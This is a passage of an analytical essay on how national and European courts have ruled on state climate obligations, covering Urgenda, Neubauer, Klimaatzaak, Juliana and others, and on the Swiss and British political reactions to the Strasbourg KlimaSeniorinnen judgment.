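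Mistakes about procedure are usually easier to correct than mistakes about policy. If judges wrongly demand another study, the government loses time and money but can still reach the same decision, whereas if they set the wrong emissions target, it has to change its policy. Delay can harm either side, though. Svendsen and Johansen expect the new requirements to bring uncertainty that may affect investment, and not only in oil, since the directive covers major industrial projects generally. A duty to study can also delay protection. The American agency took ten years after the first petition to find that greenhouse gases were dangerous.

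It is hard to answer both objections at once, because judges who accept any report make it easy for a government to carry on as before, while judges who demand a very good one start to shape the decision. The votes in Oslo suggest that judges are on firmer ground when they require a report to cover the main harm, which here was the emissions from burning the oil. No judge defended leaving those out, but five of the eleven would not have required the figures for the rest of the shelf. The majority could instead have ordered the ministry to explain why it had left out the other fields. That order would have interfered less with the policy choice, but the ministry might then have kept leaving them out.

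## How national courts have divided over climate policy

Some national courts have gone beyond reviewing procedure and required a minimum level of action. To do this without taking over climate policy, a court has to define that minimum and leave any decision to go beyond it to politicians. Courts in the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and South Korea thought they could do this, and ruled against the state. Courts in the United States, England, Spain, Sweden and Australia rejected broadly similar claims.

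### A minimum expressed as a number

The environmental foundation Urgenda won the first of these cases. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019). The Supreme Court accepted that dividing emission cuts among countries is in principle a political question (§§ 6.2–6.3), but held that courts can check whether a state has fallen below the lower limit of its fair share. It added that, because this limit may come from agreements that are not themselves binding, courts must intervene only in "clear-cut cases" (§ 6.6).

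They considered this case clear enough because of a 2007 IPCC report. In its scenario for keeping warming below 2°C, developed countries cut their emissions by 25 to 40% by 2020. Governments repeatedly endorsed that range at climate conferences between 2010 and 2015, and the court required only the 25% minimum.

The state objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group, and that the European Union had set the Netherlands a lower target. The judges answered that the climate treaties make each state responsible for its own share, and that the Dutch government had itself applied the range to the Netherlands. Dutch emissions per person were also very high, and the state had not explained why it should do less than developed countries as a whole.

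The lack of an explanation also mattered to the 25% minimum. The government had aimed for a 30% cut until 2011, then lowered its goal to the EU's 20% and argued that it could catch up after 2020, but it never showed how. A straight line to its own target for 2050 would have meant a 28% cut by 2020. The judges called 25% an "absolute minimum", but they reasoned that the state had to keep to it because it had not justified anything lower (§ 7.5.1). A government with a credible plan for catching up might therefore have been able to defend a smaller cut.

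The state also argued that this was an order to legislate, which Dutch courts may not give. The Dutch Supreme Court replied that the ban covers only orders for legislation with specific content. It said the ban exists because only the legislature may decide whether a particular law is desirable, and because a civil judgment should not bind people who took no part in the case, as a court-ordered statute would. The court thought an order to reach 25% avoided both problems because the state could still choose the means (§§ 8.2.4–8.2.7).

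That distinction is legally sound but matters less as a deadline approaches. The final ruling came on 20 December 2019, about a year before the target date. That same month, a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam closed five years earlier than planned because the government needed the emissions reduction, although the station's owner had not been a party to the case. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* records that the country met the target by the end of 2020 but then fell short of it.

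Later claimants had no comparable range for 2030, because the IPCC's next report no longer separated developed countries from the rest. The Brussels Court of Appeal therefore had to find a minimum another way. According to Belga's *Belgium, Flanders and Brussels condemned for inadequate climate policy*, Klimaatzaak and 58,586 co-plaintiffs had won a partial victory in 2021, when a lower court found the Belgian authorities negligent but ordered no cuts. On 30 November 2023 the appeal judges ordered the federal state, Flanders and the Brussels region to cut emissions by at least 55% by 2030, but found Wallonia not at fault. The court held that judges respect the separation of powers as long as they leave the choice of means to the authorities.

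*Climate Constitutionalisation in Europe* explains how the Belgian judges arrived at 55%. They started from a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, where other courts had assumed about 67%, and then took the bottom of a range of 55 to 65%. At each step they picked the assumption that demanded least of the state. They also relied heavily on EU law, which sets a 55% target for the Union as a whole. The judges were cautious, but they still had to choose the assumptions themselves rather than apply a figure that governments had agreed for countries like Belgium.

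The order left the three authorities to decide among themselves who would do what (CleanTechnica, 2023). That respects Belgian federalism, but it allows each government to wait for the others. An appeal to the Court of Cassation was pending in August 2025, and the claimants complain on Klimaatzaak's campaign page, *ALL RISE. Van arrest naar actie*, that the authorities are not carrying out the judgment.

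In a newer Dutch case, Greenpeace sued the state over the protection of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. Early in 2026 a court gave the state 18 months to set its own emissions targets for the whole economy. Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026) reports that on 24 November an appeal court refused to suspend this order while the state appeals. The appeal court did suspend it for aviation and shipping, because the lower court should not have ordered targets that Greenpeace had not asked for.

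### Sending the law back to parliament

Germany's 2019 climate statute required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 and specified little for the years after that. The young people and others who challenged it argued mainly that the state was failing to protect them from climate change. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected that argument. According to the court's own summary, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), a strategy would have been manifestly unsuitable if it lacked the goal of climate neutrality or relied only on adapting to a hotter climate. Germany's strategy had neither flaw, so the 2030 target stood.

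The claimants won on a different argument. The statute allowed so many emissions before 2030 that people might face severe restrictions on their freedom afterwards, and parliament had not planned the later cuts in enough detail to reduce that risk. This made the case look more like ordinary constitutional review, because the judges were limiting the harm a law could do to liberty rather than deciding how much protection the state owed.

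Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to explain why climate protection belonged in court. Article 20a of the German constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life "by legislation", which could mean that parliament alone decides what protection is required. In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the court answered that the article exists partly to counter the short-term outlook of electoral politics, and could not do so if day-to-day politics fully determined its content.

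Even so, the judges wrote that it is "not, in principle, for the courts" to turn the article into temperature limits or emissions targets. They used the goal parliament had already put in the statute, to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. Government advisers had converted this goal into a national carbon budget, and the emissions the law allowed would have used up most of it by 2030. The court told parliament to take such estimates into account but considered them too uncertain to serve as an exact benchmark. It was more cautious about numbers than the Brussels judges two years later.

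Relying on parliament's own goal weakens the democratic objection but does not remove it. The court treated the goal as specifying what the constitution requires, so a later parliament that wants a weaker goal has to justify the change, unless new research shows that warming is less harmful than scientists feared. This gave an ordinary statute some protection against repeal. Legislators who know this may be slower to write ambitious goals into law, as Judge Eicke feared governments would be at climate conferences.

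In another respect, the ruling strengthened parliament. The statute had left the targets after 2030 to a government ordinance, and the judges held that parliament must set the annual amounts itself or give the government much more detailed instructions. They gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to do so and kept the existing rules in force in the meantime.

In 2021 parliament went further than the court required, raising the 2030 target to 65% and bringing climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. But in 2024 it loosened the rules for enforcing the targets. Rechtsanwälte Günther's *Schriftsatz GModG 20.7.2026* (2026), a brief for complainants in a follow-up case, notes that the government must now add measures only if projections show an overshoot two years in a row. Its expert council found an overshoot in 2024 but not in 2025, so a renewed overshoot in 2026 creates no duty to act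 until 2027 at the earliest. Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik* (2026) reports that the environmental group BUND, one of the original claimants, is now challenging three more laws before the court.

South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled similarly on 29 August 2024. The country's climate law aimed for carbon neutrality by 2050 but set no emissions targets for 2031 to 2049. The judges unanimously held that this gap gave too little protection to the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and that the legislature had to settle such an essential matter itself. They gave it until 28 February 2026 to amend the law and left in place the 2030 target of a 40% cut from 2018 levels.

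Five of the nine Korean justices would also have faulted how the government calculated its yearly targets, which compared total emissions in the base year with net emissions later, but the constitution requires six votes to uphold such a complaint. As in the Norwegian oil case, judges who agreed that something was missing disagreed about how to count emissions.

### Courts that declined

In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young Americans asked a court to make the federal government prepare and carry out a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove excess carbon dioxide from the air. In January 2020 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim by two votes to one. The majority accepted that climate change was injuring some of the claimants and that there was enough evidence for a trial on whether federal policy had contributed. But it held that a court had no power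 to "order, design, supervise, or implement" such a plan. It reasoned that judges would have to assess the government's choices for decades, and that the Constitution contained no limited and precise standard for doing so.

Judge Josephine Staton, who dissented, argued that the Constitution does not allow the government to bring about the nation's destruction. She thought a court needed to show only that its order would meaningfully slow the damage, and that experts could help it find the point at which the damage becomes irreversible. She compared the task to school desegregation, which American judges began without knowing exactly what each district would have to do. The comparison counters the claim that complexity alone rules out a remedy. It is less helpful in setting a standard for judging the government's conduct, because a judge can tell more easily whether a school is excluding black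 pupils than whether a national energy plan is adequate.

The young people later amended their claim to seek mainly a declaration that the government was violating their rights. The Ninth Circuit ordered that version dismissed too, in May 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025.

In England, the campaign group Plan B Earth and several young people argued that the government's whole response to climate change violated the European Convention because it did not meet the Paris Agreement's goals. The High Court refused them permission to proceed in December 2021. *Climate Constitutionalisation in Europe* reports that the court saw an "insuperable problem" because the changing framework of climate law reflected judgements that courts should respect unless they were manifestly without reasonable foundation. The Court of Appeal also refused permission, noting that the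 claimants had no Strasbourg ruling to rely on, though the Swiss judgment has since provided one.

Greenpeace and other groups asked Spain's Supreme Court to raise the country's 2030 emissions reduction target from 23% to at least 55%. The court refused in July 2023, reasoning that Spain was meeting its part of a joint European effort and that judges who demanded more would exceed their role. The government raised the target to 32% in 2024.

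In February 2025, Sweden's Supreme Court ruled that a climate claim by a group of young people could not proceed as framed. The group wanted the court to find that the state was violating their Convention rights and to order it to do its fair share. The court said that courts cannot tell parliament or the government to take particular measures, and that the individuals did not meet the strict test from the Swiss judgment. Its refusal was narrower than the American one because it said an association might be able to bring such a case.

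Pabai Pabai and Paul Kabai live on islands in the Torres Strait that are losing land to the sea. They sued the Australian government, arguing that the ordinary law of negligence gave it a duty of care to set emissions targets in line with the best available science. In July 2025 Justice Michael Wigney found that earlier governments had paid that science little real attention when they set targets in 2015, 2020 and 2021. But he dismissed the claim because he considered such targets matters of "core government policy", to which negligence law does not apply.

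| Case | Yardstick | Order | Ground of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda*, Netherlands, 2019 | Convention rights, read with the IPCC's 25–40% range | Cut emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020 | State was below a clear minimum and had not justified it |
| *Neubauer*, Germany, 2021 | Constitution, read with the statute's temperature goal | Legislate by the end of 2022 for the years after 2030 | Law left too much of the burden to later years |
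| *Klimaatzaak*, Belgium, 2023 | Convention rights and civil liability, read with climate science and EU targets | Cut emissions by at least 55% by 2030 | Three authorities were below a minimum |
| Constitutional Court, South Korea, 2024 | Constitutional right to a healthy environment and the statute's goal for 2050 | Legislate by 28 February 2026 for 2031–2049 | Missing targets gave too little protection |
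| *Juliana*, United States, 2020 | Claimed constitutional right to a stable climate | None; claimants sought a national plan | Courts cannot design or supervise the remedy |
| *Plan B Earth*, England, 2021 | Convention rights and the Paris Agreement | None; claimants sought measures to meet the Paris goals | Courts should respect the framework unless it is plainly unreasonable |
| *Greenpeace v. Spain*, 2023 | Paris Agreement and EU law | None; claimants sought a 55% cut | Spain was meeting its EU share |
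| *Aurora*, Sweden, 2025 | Convention rights | None; claimants sought a finding of violation and a fair-share order | Standing, and no power to order particular measures |
| *Pabai*, Australia, 2025 | Duty of care in negligence | None; claimants sought targets based on the best science | Targets are core government policy |

### Why the courts divided

The division depends on whether judges think a shared target implies anything about what one country owes. *Urgenda* depended on an agreed number, but courts in Belgium and Spain both had the EU's 55% target available and reached opposite results. The Brussels judges used it to support a minimum, while the Spanish court treated Europe's division of the work as a reason not to ask for more. According to *Multilayered Non-Majoritarianism*, courts in Czechia and Italy also saw EU law as an obstacle. The Dutch judges had rejected much the same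 argument because EU law lets member states go further than their European share.

National targets do not explain the split either. Britain, Spain, Sweden and Australia all had climate targets when their courts turned claimants away. Finland has a statutory goal of carbon neutrality by 2035. Its Supreme Administrative Court accepted that organisations could ask it to review whether the government needed to do more under that law, but the organisations that brought the case lost. Existing targets can count against claimants who want stricter ones, because they show that elected politicians have already considered and decided the question.

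People challenging government inaction have a much stronger case when they can rely on a statute. In 2020 the Irish Supreme Court quashed the national climate plan because it did not explain, in the detail that a 2015 law required, how the country would move to a low-carbon economy by 2050. British courts have made similar rulings under the Climate Change Act. The German and Korean cases fall in between. Both courts left the existing 2030 targets in place but objected that parliament had set a distant goal without planning how to reach it.

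Acceptance of climate science explains even less of the division. The Ninth Circuit majority and Justice Wigney both took the danger as seriously as the Dutch judges did. The courts differed on the next step, deciding each country's fair share, which science alone cannot settle. A court that doubted the science would probably never reach that step, so a claimant may need the court to accept the science, but that is far from enough to win.

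Constitutional text does not fully explain the division. Claimants succeeded in Germany and Korea, where the constitution protects the environment, but lost in Spain and Norway, where it also does. The Dutch and Belgian courts relied on articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that do not mention the environment, while the English courts rejected a claim based on the same articles. This was partly because the courts saw their relationship with the European Court of Human Rights differently. The Dutch judges could have asked it for an advisory opinion but thought the answer clear enough without one (§ 5.6.4), whereas the English judges were unwilling to go further than its case law.

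The wording of a constitution seems to matter in the United States. In December 2024 Montana's Supreme Court ruled for a group of young people under a state constitution that guarantees a "clean and healthful environment". The federal Constitution has no comparable guarantee. But the Montana judges only had to strike down laws that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions, a far easier task than the one in *Juliana*.

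The breadth of the remedy explains the first *Juliana* ruling well, but not every loss. No court in the table granted anything as broad as the supervised national plan sought in that case. Yet the young Americans lost again after they narrowed their claim, and the Spanish groups lost even though they asked for a single percentage, as Urgenda had. A modest request makes it easier for a court to agree, but it does not give the court a reason to choose 55% over 23%.

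### How much depends on an outside standard

Every court in the table that ruled against the state could point to a standard set by someone else. The Dutch judges had a range that governments had endorsed for years, and the German and Korean judges had their own parliaments' goals. The Belgian judges had the weakest case on this point, because they had to construct part of the standard themselves. Nine cases are too few to prove a rule, and differences in legal tradition clearly played a part, but the pattern fits the judges' stated reasons. An outside standard lets a court say that it is holding politicians to a decision they have already made instead of making policy itself.

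Such a standard is not enough for claimants to win, as the Spanish and Finnish cases show. It must apply to the particular state, and the claimants must not ask for more than it supports. Judges also have little to rely on where governments have not agreed on a standard, whether for emissions or for a newer danger such as advanced AI.

Courts need much less guidance to condemn a complete failure to act than to decide whether a policy is adequate. The Dutch Supreme Court wrote that the state "cannot at any rate do nothing at all" (§ 6.3), and the German judges would have rejected a strategy that never aimed at climate neutrality. Judges can reach either conclusion without choosing a percentage for emissions cuts, because no plausible view of a state's fair share is zero. They must still be sure that the danger is real and that the state has a legal duty to protect people from it. Once a government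 has acted, a court needs a way to tell whether it has done enough. Only Judge Staton was prepared to look for one without a figure or goal that politicians had already accepted.

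## Switzerland's response to the judgment

Judge Eicke expected the Swiss judgment to distract officials from climate policy and thought it might achieve the opposite of what the majority intended. Switzerland's conduct since April 2024 is the most direct test of that prediction. So far the judgment has provoked considerable opposition and led to little new climate action, but there is not much sign that it has distracted officials.

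### The declarations in parliament

On 5 June 2024 the Council of States, the upper house of the Swiss parliament, adopted a declaration criticising the judgment. The lower house, the National Council, adopted an identical text on 12 June by 111 votes to 72, with 10 abstentions. Farge reported in *Swiss parliament snubs European court climate ruling* that the lower house accused the Court of "judicial activism" and saw no reason for further action because, in its view, Switzerland was already doing enough. One member said the women had sued "because they are a bit too hot in the summer".

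The rest of the text was more measured, judging by the summary in the Swiss government's *Bilan d'action* (2024). Both chambers thought the Court had exceeded the limits of evolutive interpretation and was risking its legitimacy, which could weaken the protection of human rights across Europe. They asked the Court to respect subsidiarity and national democratic processes, and to pay more attention to the Convention's wording and history. Eicke had made most of these points in his dissent.

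The declarations have no legal force. Article 46 of the Convention binds the whole state, including parliament, so a parliamentary vote cannot release Switzerland from the judgment. The Federal Council, the country's government, was free to disagree with parliament. In the *Bilan d'action*, it acknowledged that the Convention applies directly in Switzerland and prevails over conflicting national law. The votes still mattered politically because parliament writes the climate laws and approves the money for them.

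Parliament had some basis for saying that Switzerland had already acted. It had passed the revised CO2 Act on 15 March 2024, after the cut-off date for the Court's assessment but 25 days before the judgment. The gap in targets for 2025 to 2030 was therefore already closing when the Court ruled.

### The government's position

On 28 August 2024, the Federal Council stressed the importance of the Convention and of Switzerland's membership of the Council of Europe, but agreed with parliament that the Court had interpreted the Convention too broadly. In its view, governments, parliaments and, in a direct democracy like Switzerland, the people should choose climate measures. It also opposed giving associations wider rights to sue over climate change, and told the justice department to report by the end of 2025 on how the judgment had affected Swiss practice.

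Parliament gave the government a more specific instruction through a motion by Andrea Caroni, a member of the Council of States. The motion requires the government to join other Convention states in reminding the Court of its core task, and in particular that it should not accept public-interest claims by associations. Unlike the declarations, a motion that both chambers have passed obliges the government to act, although the government can only ask the Court to change its approach.

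On the day of the judgment, the Swiss People's Party, the largest party in parliament, called for Switzerland to leave the Council of Europe. Caroni's motion is much milder, since it would have the government work with other member states on reforming the Court, which Switzerland can only do if it remains a member.

In *Informations complémentaires du Gouvernement suisse* (2025), sent to the Committee of Ministers that November, the Swiss government warned that, under the Strasbourg criteria, people could set up associations purely to sue, and foreign-funded groups could use Swiss courts to put pressure on the government and parliament. It added that politicians seemed to want to limit associations' existing rights to sue rather than extend them.

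Swiss politicians were already impatient with lawsuits that delay construction, so these proposals should not all be counted as a backlash against Strasbourg. One of the government's examples, a 2023 bill to speed up energy projects, predates the judgment. It would stop associations from taking disputes over sixteen listed projects to the Federal Supreme Court. Another example, also from Caroni, concerns objections to building and planning projects.

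### Three reviews by the Committee of Ministers

The Committee of Ministers first examined the case on 6 March 2025. It noted that Switzerland had paid the association's costs on time, and that the association had not used its right to ask for the Swiss proceedings to be reopened. It also "noted with interest" that Switzerland had filled gaps in its legislation and produced a first estimate of its carbon budget. But it asked the government to show that its policy relied on a quantified limit on national emissions, "through a carbon budget or otherwise".

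By the second review, on 17 September 2025, Switzerland had satisfied the Committee of Ministers on most points. The Committee "strongly welcomed" the new legal framework and noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". It ended its examination of how the country was adapting to heat and informing the public. The two main questions still open were whether Switzerland would carry out its climate laws effectively and whether associations could take climate complaints to a Swiss court.

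In its *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2026), KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz objected strongly that Switzerland had only projected the emissions that would result from its existing strategy. Such a projection shows how much of the world's remaining carbon budget Switzerland intends to use. The association wanted the government to calculate how much the country is entitled to use, and then revise its targets.

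Eicke's dissent pointed towards this problem of a generous carbon budget. Switzerland now has a budget figure, and somebody would have to decide whether it is low enough. The association reports that, according to the papers for the September meeting, the Committee could not settle how to calculate a national budget because the issues were too complex. This supports Eicke's view that neither the Court nor the Committee could do such work.

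The judgment's wording also helped Switzerland, because it allows an equivalent to a carbon budget. The Committee's members may also have been cautious because any strict method they imposed on Switzerland could later apply to their own governments.

#### The climate council

The Committee instead invited Switzerland to consider setting up an independent national body to monitor climate policy and make recommendations to politicians. Several European countries, including Germany, have one. Such a body could do the technical assessment that judges and diplomats cannot, and since it would only advise, elected politicians would still make the decisions. The invitation was a sensible answer to both the competence and legitimacy objections.

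Switzerland's opponents in the case submitted a legal opinion on how a Swiss council might work and a study of foreign models. *National climate advisory bodies* (Averchenkova, 2026), a submission from the London School of Economics, gave the Committee further advice on designing one.

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Council told the Committee that it would not create a climate council. According to Greenpeace Schweiz's *Klima-Urteil* (2026), the government instead offered ProClim, a Swiss network of climate scientists, regular exchanges with the Federal Council and the environment minister, Albert Rösti. It also offered to consider more precise rules for its own monitoring of climate policy after 2030. Cordelia Bähr, the association's lead lawyer, replied that a climate council is meant to check policy independently and continuously, not just to supply more knowledge.

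*Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) describes Switzerland's refusal to create a climate council as part of a pattern of resistance that began as soon as the Court delivered its judgment. Greenpeace Schweiz went further, citing the refusal as evidence that Switzerland refuses to implement the judgment. Greenpeace's claim overstates the refusal's legal significance, because the Court never required a climate council and the Committee only invited Switzerland to consider one. The refusal would matter more if the government's alternative proved too weak to show whether its policies were working.

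#### The decision of December 2026

The Committee reviewed the case for the third time at its 1577th human rights meeting and published its decision on 4 December 2026. It declined to close the case and will return to it by December 2027, according to Blick's *«Aînées pour le climat»* (2026). A news agency report in Südostschweiz adds that the Committee saw a risk that Switzerland would miss its 2030 target under current plans. It asked the authorities to explain how they would reach the target and whether they would improve the legislation.

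The Committee welcomed an outside expert report that Switzerland had commissioned on the oversight of its climate policy. It did not insist on a climate council, but asked for details of how the government's alternative would work. Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026) presents the decision as a clear finding that Switzerland is not complying, whereas the agency's account describes a milder tone.

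The Committee has few ways to apply more pressure. It cannot fine a government or change a Swiss law. It can keep the case on its agenda, and it can ask the Court to rule on whether a state has failed to comply if two thirds of the members entitled to vote agree. It made such requests about Azerbaijan in 2017 and Türkiye in 2022, in cases where the applicants were in prison.

### What changed after April 2024

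The government's *Bilan d'action* lists the revised CO2 Act among the measures Switzerland took after the judgment, but a later page shows that parliament passed the Act on 15 March 2024, before the judgment. The Committee made a similar mistake in September 2025, when it welcomed a framework that Switzerland had adopted "following the Court's judgment". Much of that framework took effect after the judgment, but its main laws came from earlier decisions.

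| Change | Timing | Likely effect of the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Target of halving emissions by 2030 | Government announced it internationally in 2017; parliament passed it on 15 March 2024 | None, since it came first |
| Law on a secure supply of renewable electricity | Parliament passed it on 29 September 2023; voters approved it after the judgment | Probably none |
| Detailed climate ordinances | One was already out for consultation when the Court ruled; consultation on the other began in June 2024 | Little, since the new laws needed them anyway |
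| Estimate of future national emissions | Government gave it to the Committee by 2025 | Probably substantial |
| Outside report on the oversight of climate policy | Followed the Committee's invitation of September 2025 | Probably substantial |
| Wider rights for associations to sue | No change in legislation by November 2025 | None so far |

The emissions estimate is the response most likely to be a real effect of the judgment. Switzerland had told the Court that no established method existed, but it gave the Committee a first estimate within a year of losing the case. Switzerland might have published something similar anyway under other reporting duties, such as those in the Paris Agreement, but the Committee had asked for this information specifically.

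The judgment therefore seems to have changed what Switzerland reports more than how much it emits. Defenders of process-based review would hope for roughly this outcome, but it falls well short of what the association wanted, because neither the estimate nor the expert report has led to a stricter target.

#### Missing the target anyway

Reto Burkard, the head of the climate division at the Federal Office for the Environment, said at a conference in Bern on 30 October 2025 that Switzerland would miss its 2030 targets, "and massively so", according to a press report that the association translated for the Committee.

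One reason is that the government planned to achieve about a third of the cuts by paying for projects abroad. It needed credits for 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide but had so far obtained only 13,649 tonnes' worth, about 0.04% of what it needed. Burkard said that closing the gap would take 400 million francs a year from the federal budget, and that even then there would be too little time.

He held parliament mainly responsible. He said he had always made clear that the domestic measures would not be enough to halve emissions, and that hardly anyone in federal politics was interested in the climate any more. His office already produced plenty of studies. He said "What we don't need are more targets" and asked instead for measures that people would accept and that could get through parliament.

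These remarks undermine parliament's claim in June 2024 that Switzerland was already doing enough, since the country's own senior climate official expected it to fail. But they also suggest that the Court focused on something other than the main obstacle. Most of the Court's checklist concerns targets, budgets and evidence of progress. Switzerland now has a target for 2030 but lacks political support for the measures that would meet it, and judges cannot create that support.

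The judgment also did not visibly speed up the next law. In September 2024 the government expected to begin consultation in January 2026 on climate policy for 2031 to 2040. In early 2026 the association was still expecting a draft, by June. The government published an outline in September 2025, but Klima-Allianz Schweiz's *Bundesratsvorschlag zur Klimapolitik geht an der Realität vorbei* (2025) criticised it for continuing to rely on public subsidies and emissions cuts abroad, an approach that was already failing.

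There is little evidence of distraction apart from this delay, which Eicke might see as a sign of it. The human rights unit of the Federal Office of Justice wrote the government's main reports to the Committee. The *Bilan d'action* is 12 pages long and the report on associations is eight. Climate officials must have supplied some of the technical material, but this is a small burden for a national government. In his reported remarks, Burkard complained about parliament's lack of interest, not about the litigation.

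#### Access to Swiss courts

Even Judge Eicke had agreed with the finding on access to a court, so that part of the judgment should have been the easiest to carry out.

The first test was a request from nine farmers and five agricultural associations, who in March 2024 asked the federal environment department to make Switzerland meet its commitments on emissions. On 20 September 2024 the department refused to consider the request, reasoning that climate change did not affect the farmers individually enough and that none of the associations had the specific purpose of protecting people's human rights against climate change. The department applied the existing Swiss rules and did not explicitly discuss what the Strasbourg Court had said about associations.

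The farmers appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, where the case was still pending in November 2025. The court's decision may not settle the matter, because the Strasbourg criteria also require an association to have the purpose of defending human rights. An agricultural association could fail that test even if the court fully accepted the Strasbourg ruling.

In December 2025 a court in the canton of Zug allowed a climate lawsuit against the cement company Holcim to proceed. The association lists this as progress, but the defendant is a company, so the ruling does not show whether Swiss judges will review state inaction.

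### Overreach or weak enforcement

Critics can cite this history as proof that the Court went too far, since a democratic country with a strong legal tradition has rejected its reasoning. Supporters can reply that every international court depends on governments to carry out its judgments, and that governments often avoid complying with burdensome ones.

Switzerland's resistance to the judgment does not by itself show that the critics are right. Whether the Court exceeded its powers depends on what the Convention means, not on the losing side's opinion. Southern US states resisted school desegregation for years after 1954, and few lawyers now take this as evidence that the Supreme Court was wrong. Similarly, Switzerland's payment of the costs within two weeks does not show that the judgment was right.

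Eicke warned that judges should take care when voters have rejected a law, and the reaction in the Swiss parliament supports that warning. Large majorities there thought the Court had interfered with Swiss democracy. Because the Court depends on governments' cooperation, it has reason to worry about its legitimacy in practice, even if its legal reasoning is sound.

Still, judicial overreach does not explain everything that followed. Parliament itself chose the 2030 target, so if Switzerland misses it, the reason will not be that judges demanded too much. The government also rejected a climate council that could not have overruled anyone. It would have had little reason to do so if its only concern were that judges might take decisions away from voters. It may have thought a new body unnecessary or preferred to avoid regular criticism from independent experts.

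The dispute over access to courts fits either explanation. The government resisted a finding on which all the judges agreed, which suggests that it objected to more than the controversial parts of the judgment. But it says it objects to lawsuits by associations whose members could not sue themselves, and Eicke had objected to those too. One way to tell the two explanations apart would be to propose letting affected individuals challenge the government's failure to carry out existing climate laws, which Eicke would have accepted. If the government opposed that too, its objection could hardly be to overreach.

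Switzerland's response to another Strasbourg judgment offers a comparison. In *Beeler v. Switzerland* (2022), the Court found that the country discriminated against widowers by ending their pensions when their youngest child came of age, while widows kept theirs. The authorities stopped this practice without waiting for parliament to change the law, despite the cost. This suggests that Switzerland obeys expensive judgments when they apply a familiar right, which slightly favours the critics. But continuing to pay a pension is much simpler than changing a country's energy use. A better comparison would be a judgment that was as hard to carry out as the climate judgment but rested on settled law.

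The German parliament's response to the 2021 ruling shows that politicians do not always resist when a court criticises their climate targets. They may accept criticism more readily from their own constitutional court than from judges in Strasbourg, but the German ruling also came shortly before a federal election in which climate policy was prominent. A Swiss court ruling could test this explanation more clearly. If Swiss judges applied the Strasbourg criteria to a suitable association and the government complied, the problem would seem to lie with the international court's authority rather than with judicial review of climate policy in general.

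The judgment's effect on emissions will be harder to measure, because nobody can observe what Switzerland would have done if the women had lost. Researchers could compare Switzerland's law for 2031 to 2040 with the government's plans from before April 2024, and with new laws in similar countries without such a judgment. If Switzerland alone added a binding limit on total emissions or stronger independent oversight, the judgment would deserve some of the credit. If its policy changed in much the same way as its neighbours', Eicke's doubts about the value of going to Strasbourg would seem more justified.

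## The British reaction

The Swiss judgment bound only Switzerland, but in Britain it became an argument for leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. British politicians were already debating withdrawal, mainly because of migration. In June 2022, for example, an interim order from the Strasbourg court had helped stop the first flight of asylum seekers to Rwanda.

### How a Swiss case affects British law

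The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on Convention rights in British courts. Judges must take Strasbourg's rulings into account, and since *Ullah* in 2004 they have generally tried to give claimants the same protection as Strasbourg would, "no more, but certainly no less". The Plan B Earth claim failed in 2021 partly because no Strasbourg ruling supported it, so a similar claim might now do better. Setzer, a climate law scholar at the London School of Economics, expected the Strasbourg judgment to influence British cases because the High Court had suggested that it would "keep pace with Strasbourg jurisprudence".

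The Swiss ruling gave British claimants a new argument, but British courts still cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so Parliament keeps the final say in domestic law. The ruling also increased the risk that Britain would lose a climate case in Strasbourg.

### The first responses

Claire Coutinho, then the Conservative energy secretary, wrote on social media that the decision concerned her. According to edie's *UK Energy Secretary slams EU court ruling*, she argued that elected politicians should decide climate policy because it affects security, energy supply and the wider economy. The headline makes the common British mistake of calling the Court an EU court. It belongs to the Council of Europe, which Britain did not leave when it left the European Union.

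Ekins, an Oxford law professor who heads the Judicial Power Project at the think tank Policy Exchange, went further three days after the judgment. He argued that it was one of a series of rulings in which the Court had invented obligations, above all on immigration and asylum, and concluded that it "helps seal the case" for withdrawal. His argument depends on the series, because a single judgment against another country would be a weak reason to leave a treaty. He also noted that Parliament could amend the Human Rights Act so that British judges need not follow the ruling, although claimants could still go to Strasbourg.

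Critics stressed that Eicke, the only judge who dissented on Article 8, was British. De Fossard's *Climate change is not a matter for human rights law*, in *The Spectator*, quoted him at length, and the dissent had "rightly received considerable coverage", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *European Court of Human Rights rules that climate change mitigation* (2024). In January 2025 the Conservative peer Lord Callanan praised an "excoriating" opinion from "the UK-appointed judge", as Parallel Parliament's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) records. Britain nominates three candidates but does not appoint its judge. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly elects one of the three, who sits independently of the government.

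Eicke's nationality does not strengthen his reasoning, and he did not share the conclusion that Ekins drew from it. Solicitor News' *UK’s EX-ECHR judge warns* (2025) reports that in October 2025, a month after leaving the Court, Eicke called the Court "more necessary and more relevant than it has been for decades". It is consistent to think that the Court overreached on climate change and that Britain should stay.

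Some supporters of climate action were uneasy too. Flesher, in *Why environmentalists should worry about the ECHR’s Swiss climate ruling*, backed net zero but feared voters would turn against it if they felt judges had imposed it on them. Ball, in *Has the ECHR overreached on climate change*, saw the appeal of holding governments to their treaties but, after talking to several lawyers, called the ruling an ambitious interpretation of the Court's remit.

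### The parties and the Convention

In their manifesto for the general election of July 2024, three months after the judgment, the Conservatives said they would put Britain's security ahead of a foreign court if they had to choose, but they did not promise to leave the Convention. Reform UK, a party to their right, promised to leave, as part of its plan to stop migrants crossing the Channel in small boats.

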